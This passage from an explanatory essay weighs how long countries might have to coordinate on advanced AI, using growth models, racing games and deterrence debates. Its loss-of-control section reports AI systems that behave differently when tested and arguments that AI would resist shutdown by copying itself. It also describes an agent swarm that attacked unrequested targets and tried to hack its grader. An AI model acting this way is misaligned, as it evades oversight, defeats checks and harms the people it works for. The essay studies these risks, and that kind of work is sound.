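The shortest figures are for how far ahead the leader has to be, and most of the longer ones are for how long it needs to build and field the weapons. If a missile shield takes three years to build, a rival six months behind will have two and a half years before it is finished to design decoys and new ways to deliver warheads, using AI as good as the AI that designed the shield. A lead of a few months could therefore bring dominance over a nuclear power only through something that needs little construction. Cyberattacks are the most likely candidate, and Winter-Levy finds their effect on nuclear command systems the hardest to assess.

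A nuclear arsenal could protect the follower from invasion, but it would give the follower only limited influence over AI and the rules for it. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear threats work best when a state's territory or the survival of its government is at stake. A threat to start a nuclear war over how a rival trains its next model would be much harder to believe.

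## Can one country outgrow the rest of the world, and how long would that take?

Nuclear weapons cannot stop a rival's economy from growing. If one country produced nearly everything the world makes, the others would have little left to bargain with. Writing for Forethought in August 2025, Tom Davidson argued that growth that keeps accelerating would turn a modest lead into an enormous one. In a February 2026 publication for RAND, Tobias Sytsma used a model to work out when a lead in AI reinforces itself and when it fades.

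### How accelerating growth widens a lead

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and after a century of equal growth it would still be about eight times as large.

Davidson argues that full automation would end this stability. A country today can build more machines, but it cannot build more people to run them. If AI and robots did all the work, a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with a simple equation:

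Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly an economy's size raises its growth rate. As an illustration, suppose the leader starts with an output of 2, the follower starts with 1, and k is 0.01 a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
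| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The ratio takes 25 years to rise from 2 to 3, but only nine years to rise from 6 to 51. The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so a real economy would have to stop following it before then.

As with AI models, a constant lead in time becomes a larger gap as growth speeds up. The follower in this example stays 50 years behind. Davidson gives a more realistic case, in which the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3%, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, its economy will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times the size of the follower's.

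Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour across the economy, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

### Why the leader needs half the world economy

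The equation treats each country as a closed economy, but countries that trade with one another grow together. If the United States, with its quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries, they could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output before it could stop trading with the others without being outgrown.

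He thinks the leader in AI might outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 72% of world output, and the same rise would give China two-thirds. This is weak evidence about timing, since Britain's rise took 400 years and a country with 1% of world output has much more room to grow than one with 25%.

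A group of allies could start closer to the threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over half of world output, but the group would lose its majority if any one of them left.

Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. To make advanced chips without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the company's lithography machines. Davidson replies that a leader with most of the world's output could survive losing trade. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output and stay on course for dominance. It could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to leave in order to get a trade deal that preserved its lead. A few weeks or months of slower growth would matter little to an economy that doubled every year.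 But if its rivals kept ASML and the Taiwanese chip factories, the leader could lose more than they did.

Members of a dominant bloc might also worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this worry would stop them. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and if the leader were a single country, its government could prevent a split.

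### Copying as an equaliser

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can copy it, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. In AI, even a small disclosure can help rivals. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer a question. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Physical products are harder still to protect, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

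The leader's own companies would speed this up. AI can design a better factory, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell their AI to manufacturers in Germany, for example, which would then build the new robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

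Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is a group of democracies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power with the help of obedient AI systems might also try. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

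The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites research showing that economies diverged widely when modern growth began, and other research showing that growth has converged in recent decades. Copying the leader may work less well if the leader has much better AI. If a follower's engineers needed a year to understand a new machine, the leader might have replaced it several times by then.

In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), diffusion also determines the catch-up time, which is the number of months the leader could halt development and still be ahead. Diffusion therefore makes it riskier for the leader to stop without a deal, even as it keeps followers in the race.

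### How quickly factories could build more factories

A lead of a few months matters economically only if output can multiply within a few months. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast output could grow if robots and AI replaced every worker. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how quickly the whole system could copy itself. It finds that output could double roughly every year, even with no new science.

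A more detailed calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time between nine months and 1.2 years, after allowing for costlier minerals, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction delays. If people consumed part of the output instead of reinvesting all of it, the range would be 1.2 to 2.2 years.

An economy could grow this fast only after it had shifted from consumer goods and services to machinery, metals and construction. Binder expects total production to take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

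He notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times the follower's production. But his calculation holds technology fixed, so growth settles at a constant rate and the ratio stays at four. The leader would pull further away only if new technology kept shortening the doubling time. The table shows how much this acceleration would matter for a country that starts with 25% of world output, if the rest of the world follows the same path after a delay.

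| Output doubles every | Leader's share with a 6-month lead | Leader's share with a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 32% | 57% |
| 3 months | 57% | 99% |
| 1 month | 96% | Over 99.9% |

If output doubled every year, America's current lead of about six months would raise its share of world output only from 25% to 32%. The lead would bring overwhelming dominance only if factories could double in about a month. Davidson thinks factories may eventually be able to double within weeks, but reaching that speed would probably take years of industrial progress. A rival could use those years to close the gap in AI.

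Davidson's estimate for a single company shows the same difficulty. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI bought $1 trillion of factories and equipment. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its stock every month to overtake it within nine months. In the original Forethought post, Davidson thought this was unlikely, because he expected physical capital to take about a year to double just after AI matched human workers. He later added that it was more plausible if a software intelligence explosion had already happened by then.

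Even a twofold economic lead might bring military dominance. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why such a lead could amount to 30 years of technological progress. They also consider whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the industrial race that follows.

Economic dominance might not last, because the leading country would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, where most of the Sun's energy is available because less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system's energy would keep its advantage after growth stopped.

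### The four gaps in RAND's model

RAND's model compares a leading bloc of countries with a following one, and tracks four gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how good each side's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how much of its economy's work each side gives to AI.
- **Hardware:** how many chips and data centres, and how much energy, each side has to run AI.
- **Capital:** how many other machines, buildings and tools each side has.

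A lead in one of these areas can widen the leads in the others. Better AI is useful for more jobs, so businesses deploy more of it. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the technology. Better AI and wider use both raise income, and the leader can spend the extra income on hardware and other capital. Imitation and saturated markets shrink the gaps.

If both sides have plenty of hardware and the technology gap does not widen by itself, the lead grows when

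β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β measures how strongly wider deployment improves the technology, and ρ how strongly better technology increases deployment. The other two symbols are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close on their own. Suppose each gap closes at a rate of 0.2 a year, and β and ρ are both 0.3. The lead grows because the product of β and ρ, 0.09, is greater than the product of the two closing rates, 0.04. If both gaps start at 1 on RAND's logarithmic scale, each initially loses 0.2 a year to imitation and saturation but gains 0.3 from the other. If β and ρ were 0.1, each gap would initially gain 0.1 a year and lose 0.2, and the follower would catch up.

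If better AI speeds up AI research so much that the technology gap widens by itself, the lead always grows. RAND classifies these cases as intelligence explosions.

A shortage of hardware can favour the leader. The leader can't deploy AI faster than it can build data centres, but it can use its higher income to build them faster than the follower can, and then only the leader can afford to overcome the shortage. Slow investment in other capital delays the growth of the income gap without changing its direction, unless hardware is also scarce.

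### What the simulations found

Like Davidson and Houlden, RAND used a Monte Carlo simulation, with 4,000 runs that each covered 20 years of competition. The leader began with a temporary head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Capital adjusted quickly to differences in productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

RAND labels a run "DEA-100" if the lead is self-reinforcing and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. At that point, a leader that spent 10% of its income on hardware would invest as much in one year as the follower earned in ten.

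| Head start | DEA-100 share, fast capital | DEA-100 share, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs, and this share hardly changed with the length of the head start, although a longer head start made extreme dominance more common. In the remaining runs the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher.

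About half of the runs reached DEA-100, but that doesn't mean dominance has a 50% chance, because most runs included an intelligence explosion by assumption. The parameter for the technology gap's own growth could take any value from −0.3 to 0.5 with equal probability, and just over 60% of that range is positive, which produces an intelligence explosion.

The upper limit of 0.5 is a rough guess. RAND took Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, and assumed that half of that progress mattered for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up was unavailable to the follower. If either share were half as large, fewer than half of the runs would contain an explosion.

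In a companion post from RAND, the median time to DEA-100 is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took only three years. These medians exclude every run that would have taken more than 20 years, so they understate how long dominance would typically take. They also count from the start of the competition in the model, and the model does not predict when AI able to replace human workers will arrive.

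### How much a late response loses

RAND tested two late policy responses in the runs that reached DEA-100, letting the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. Full-stack denial restricts chips and supply chains to slow both the leader's research and its expansion. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI.

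| Policy | Intelligence explosion? | DEA-100s avoided, weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Yes | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Full-stack denial | No | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a DEA-100, it still delayed the DEA-100 by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and about seven years without one.

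Acting earlier helped most when there was an explosion. In those cases, strong denial prevented about 25% of DEA-100s if it began early, roughly twice as many as if it began at a fivefold gap. RAND concludes that timing matters more than force, but this fits the cases without an explosion less well. There, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it prevented three times as many DEA-100s as weak denial.

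The policies did poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because of how RAND defined them. Even strong denial lowers the technology gap's own growth rate by only 0.06, when that rate can be as high as 0.5. RAND did not test halting frontier development or an agreement under which the leader restrained itself. The simulations therefore suggest that a follower already far behind can do little on its own, but they do not show that a joint agreement would fail.

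### Dominance without an intelligence explosion

In 82 of the 4,000 runs, the leader reached a hundredfold income gap even though its technological lead was not self-reinforcing. In 80 of these runs, the gap came mainly from reinvesting income in hardware, and in the other two it came from the loop between deployment and better technology. A slow takeoff therefore does not guarantee that the window for coordination stays open.

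Given the range RAND used, about 1,500 runs should have had no intelligence explosion, and only 82 of them, about 5%, took this route to extreme dominance. But the gap was still growing in roughly two-fifths of those 1,500 runs, mostly too slowly to reach a hundredfold within 20 years. A slow takeoff would probably give governments more than a decade before the gap became extreme, though the follower could be on course to lose for much of that time.

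All these results depend on strong assumptions. RAND assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, that it reliably does what its operators want, and that nobody loses control of it. In a version where AI replaces people imperfectly, the feedback through deployment is weak while people still do most of the work and gets stronger as AI does more of it. Dominance remains possible but could take more or less time.

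The model also leaves out alliances, most trade and the ways institutions might respond, and it measures income, not military or political power. RAND describes falling behind as essentially permanent, but also says a follower could in principle still contest the leader's position.

Davidson likewise assumes that AI automates both mental and physical work, and he calls his conclusions speculative. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Even RAND's fastest run took about three years to reach a hundredfold gap, so rivals would have time to notice they were losing and decide whether to attack.

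## Could the chance to agree end before anyone has won?

Rivals that see themselves losing might attack, but the chance of a deal could disappear before they do if the leader stops wanting one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when the leader would stop wanting a deal.

### What each side gains by racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

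Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". At an enmity of 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The danger depends on what the teams know about one another. The table shows values calculated from the model's formulas for teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

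| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, a team slightly behind can overtake the leader by cutting precautions, so the leader has to cut them too. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.4, while a lead of 1 or more lets the leader be completely safe.

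The teams in this model cannot make agreements, but their payoffs show what an agreement would be worth to each of them. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 would both choose a safety level of 0.5. If neither knows who is ahead, each has a 25% chance of winning safely, and a binding agreement on complete safety would raise that to 50%. If both know who is ahead, the agreement would raise the leader's chance from 50% to 100%, but the follower would get nothing either way and so has no reason to sign.

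RAND's model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, has two equal countries. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build AGI receives A and the second receives B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. Countries that choose the same pace have an equal chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, when

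(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and c is 3. Accelerating is then better whatever the other country does only if a country that accelerates alone has more than an 87.5% chance of being first. Above that point the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would prefer that neither did. Below it, each country will do what it expects the other to do.

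Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Suppose a country that accelerated alone would gain 10 if AGI arrived in the current round, but lose 1 in ordinary returns if it did not. The country would do better by holding back only while the chance of arrival was below about 9% per round. The model keeps this chance constant, but in reality it may rise as research advances. In that case, an agreement that was stable for years could break down shortly before AGI arrives.

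### When the leader stops wanting a deal

The two countries in RAND's model are equal, so the model does not show how a lead changes their incentives. The next table uses the same numbers but gives one country a lead. If both race, the leader wins with the probability in the first column. If they agree, they avoid the cost of racing and share the benefits equally, so each receives 6.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's payoff from racing | Follower's payoff from racing | Each side's payoff from agreement | Leader's choice |
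|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 6 | Agreement |
| 70% | 4.6 | 1.4 | 6 | Agreement |
| 87.5% | 6 | 0 | 6 | Either |
| 95% | 6.6 | −0.6 | 6 | Racing |

As the leader becomes more likely to win, it gains less from an equal agreement, and eventually it prefers to race. The follower gains more and more from such an agreement, but can't get one once the leader prefers to race.

An unequal deal might still be possible. Racing leaves the two countries worse off by 6 in total, so there is always some division that both prefer. Even when the leader has a 95% chance of winning, an agreement worth 8 to the leader and 4 to the follower would be better for both. Trust is the harder problem, because if the leader becomes dominant, nothing forces it to keep giving the follower its 4. A growing lead therefore rules out an equal deal first, and rules out any deal only once the follower can no longer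 rely on the leader's promises.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a different conclusion about the leader. Their model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which can each race or pause. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A safe win has a payoff of 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control has a payoff between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner takes. If the winner loses control, both states get a payoff of −C, where C can be far greater than 1.

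If the winner takes everything and both sides are fairly sure about what it takes to build superintelligence, a state whose rival pauses will also pause when

C > 5.2 × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing its choice alone. In an even race, q is 0.5 for both, so a mutual pause is stable if C is above about 1.6. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, it would pause even if C were zero, but the laggard would pause only if C were above about 3.7. The table shows the stable outcomes.

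| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | Even race | Frontrunner has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 3 | Both pause or both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The frontrunner in this model is willing to pause because it keeps its lead, so it slows down somewhat but will probably still win. Such a pause is closer to careful development than to a real moratorium. In the adapted RAND table, the leader eventually refuses a deal because agreeing means giving up its advantage. Whether a leader wants a deal may therefore depend less on the size of its lead than on whether the deal lets it keep that lead.

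### Is agreement easiest before anyone knows who will win?

When either side could lose, both have a reason to agree on common rules as insurance. The models partly support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safer when they know less. In Roussel and colleagues' model, doubling the uncertainty about building superintelligence lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes stable in an even race from about 1.6 to 0.8. But ignorance also makes a deal hard to verify. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, and Abraham and colleagues think cooperation will work only if each country can check what the other is doing.

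The opposing view is that a clear lead makes restraint easier. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make its AI safe, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not start a preventive war first and that the American government would treat safety as an important goal. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a clear lead helps only when both sides greatly fear losing control. When the harm from losing control is set at 5, evenly matched sides could either pause or race, while a clear lead results in a pause. When it is set at 3, a clear lead makes agreement impossible because the laggard keeps racing.

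Stronger evidence of danger helps in all three models because it makes the players think a disaster is more likely or would be worse. Doubts about whether the winner would dominate also help. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a table in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because the winner might not dominate. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, although it should still race against one that doesn't. Only the order of the numbers matters.

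Roussel and colleagues argue that governments already take the danger more seriously. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. But a government gives up very little by signing a declaration, so its signature is weak evidence of whether it would give up a lead.

Evidence of the danger may also come late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, but these models also help to build their successors. An agreement is therefore probably easiest after the danger has become convincing and before one side is confident of winning, though there may be no such period.

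### Would rivals sabotage the leader first?

A follower that can't get a deal could try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

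Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with superintelligence could dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and that either would threaten the rivals' survival. In their account, promises of peaceful use would not reassure the rivals, who could sabotage the project because data centres are too big to hide easily, most companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this restraint would last for "some years", until states can agree on something easier to verify.

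*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default outcome. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and tampering with models, then escalate to destroying data centres. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it.

Critics doubt both conditions. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this is the latest point at which a rival could possibly react. Automation also increases gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a company crosses the line. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, but a rival needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also points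 to unclear red lines and limited visibility. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the strategy's proponents admit.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put months to years between full automation and superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. They add that deterrence can work without a precise red line, as it does for cyberattacks on the American power grid. The forecasts mostly support them on timing. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the speed-up, which shows that outsiders can be far from knowing what a company has achieved. Foreign spies may know more, but nobody can be sure they would find out in time.

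MIRI also argues that sabotage would only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In MIRI's experience, people playing the United States and Chinese governments in exercises often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both sides keep going at a slower pace. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make the related objection that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well continue.

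However, a delay could be enough for coordination. If sabotage made both sides lose one month in every three, a 12-month takeoff would last 18 months. Even an unsuccessful threat could slow a project, because the state would have to spend time and money protecting it.

States could turn to war if they run out of limited ways to interfere with rivals' AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect leading projects to become better protected, partly because AI can find and fix their security flaws. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, a rival could rely only on missiles, and might fire them at a data centre in the mistaken belief that a dangerous system was being trained there. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

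Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger, because the island is already a possible cause of war.

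The threat of sabotage therefore probably lengthens the window while attacks are covert and cause only delays. It could shorten the window once an open attack is the only option left, because the rival would have to strike before the leader was too far ahead to stop. The two sides would then have to agree before that strike, perhaps well before anyone was dominant.

Other researchers want to reduce the temptation to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would make a surprise attack less useful, but it would also make sabotage less effective at slowing a reckless rival. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that protecting a project too heavily could look like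 an escalation.

### AI that nobody controls

A country could also lose control of the AI that was supposed to make it dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this most likely when AI systems design their successors with very little human oversight. Rendall and colleagues explain why developers might not notice that an AI has the wrong goals. Training rewards an AI's behaviour, but developers mostly can't see the reasons for that behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. The most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. If people rely on such a system to design and check the next one, they may not find out that the new system's goals are wrong until it is too capable to correct.

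Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a hostile superintelligence only before it became superintelligent. Almost any goal would give it a reason to prevent a shutdown, and it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. This fits Kokotajlo's view that the point of no return would come before any visible takeover.

Racing makes it more likely that the chance to agree will end before anyone has won. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

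Amodei gives the most specific recent date for a related danger. In September 2026, he worried that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. He was alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its work. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could create a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

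Amodei says "could", gives no probability, and expects the possible damage to keep growing after 2027 if safeguards do not improve. He does not forecast that humanity will permanently lose control that year. As Anthropic's chief executive, he knows more than most people about unreleased models, but he doesn't explain in the essay how he arrived at 6 to 12 months. An attack that people eventually contained might help coordination by convincing governments of the danger, but it could also disrupt the communications and computer systems they would need to respond.

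Surveys give only a vague idea of when a real loss of control might happen. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Respondents could count an AI that was not superintelligent or that failed to gain power. The survey also predates the recent acceleration in AI research.

People could lose control even if every AI did what its user wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a gradual version, in which competition pushes companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to AI. A company that insisted on human approval would lose business to faster rivals, and a government might fear losing a war for the same reason. Eventually people would have little influence over the economy or the state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give no date for this.

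### A small group that takes power

Anyone who seizes a country by force normally needs the help of soldiers, officials and technicians, each of whom can refuse. AI that obeyed a few people could do much of their work instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count world domination by an individual or group that controls AGI among the catastrophic risks of AI. Making AI follow instructions would not prevent this, and would make the AI more useful to such a group.

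Rendall and colleagues, citing Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. A country could therefore win the race while its citizens lost control of their government. Other countries would then have to deal with rulers who had never accepted the earlier agreements and might have little reason to keep them.

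Neither paper estimates when a group could do this. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a reasonable marker for when AI could replace most of the planners, analysts and programmers such a group would need. The AI Futures Project thinks it could arrive before 2028. Replacing soldiers would take longer, because it requires robots or other weapons. A president or general who already commanded an army would face a smaller obstacle than a company's executives would. But the executives and their staff would have access to the most capable models first, possibly months before the public knew they existed.

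### Rules that nobody can change

Several rival governments could each use AI to lock in their rule at home, without a coup or a world government. The window for changing how they used AI would then close, although none of them had defeated the others. Oppressive regimes often fall because a ruler dies, the police stop obeying or opponents organise. AI could watch for opposition and enforce the rules without growing old or changing sides. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable because superintelligence would be so good at coercion and manipulation.

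Values could become fixed in the same way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that reckless development of AGI may lock in certain values and leave the world permanently worse than it could have been, even if it avoids other catastrophes. They call this a "mistopia", William MacAskill's term, but do not estimate how soon it could happen. The earliest date would depend on when AI became reliable enough to enforce rules without human help, and on whether people gave it that power.

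An agreement could itself produce lock-in. If AI let countries make binding promises, that would solve the follower's problem in the earlier example, because the leader could no longer break its word after it became dominant. But if AI enforced a treaty that nobody could amend, governments could not correct mistakes in it, and early signers would have to choose the terms while they knew little about the systems it covered.

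## Why do the estimates run from months to decades?

Most estimates of the window's length come from forecasts of other things, such as superintelligence, missile defence or economic growth. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast episode from late November, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely for the next 10 to 15 years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity, whose effects take decades to spread.

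The table puts these forecasts and some earlier ones on a single scale. "Stated" means that the length of the period is given in the source, though not necessarily as a window for coordination.

| Source | Date | Opening event | Closing event | Assumed speed | Window in years | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | September 2026 | Publication | AI agents could take over the internet | Not given | 0.5–1 | Stated |
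| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI speeds up research and nobody slows it down | Under 1, with a 35–65% chance | Inferred |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | AI speeds up research, but chips may run short | 1–3 | Inferred from stated probabilities |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could automate all of them | Software, chips and spending all grow | 3 | Stated |
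| Pimpale | 2026 | Publication | Affordable defences against a nuclear arsenal | Military hardware becomes ten times cheaper | 8–10 | Inferred |
| RAND | February 2026 | Competition with AI that can replace workers | Leader earns 100 times the follower's income | Intelligence explosion | 10 (3 in the fastest runs) | Stated |
| RAND | February 2026 | Same | Same | No intelligence explosion | 14.5 | Stated |
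| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Publication | Full automation | An early software explosion is unlikely | About 13 | Inferred |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | Publication | Growth above 10% a year | AI improves fast, the economy slowly | More than 10–15 | Inferred |
| Knight First Amendment Institute | April 2025 | Publication | None named | Adoption takes decades | Decades | Inferred |

Some rows start from the day of publication and others from a milestone that AI has not reached. This difference hardly affects the fastest forecast. Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November 2026, less than 14 months before the end of 2027, so starting from that date would lengthen their window by only a couple of months. The choice of which event closes the window makes a much larger difference.

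### The same takeoff with four different endings

Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in July 2027, governments accept that same day that coordination is urgent, and superintelligence follows 12 months later.

| Closing event | Extra assumption | Window |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | The dangerous system finishes training three months before superintelligence | 9 months |
| One country has superintelligence | None | 12 months |
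| That country can stop a nuclear attack | A working missile shield takes three more years to build | 4 years |
| That country earns 100 times its rival's income | This takes ten more years, RAND's median with an explosion | 11 years |

Two analysts could agree on every date in the development of AI and still give windows of nine months and 11 years.

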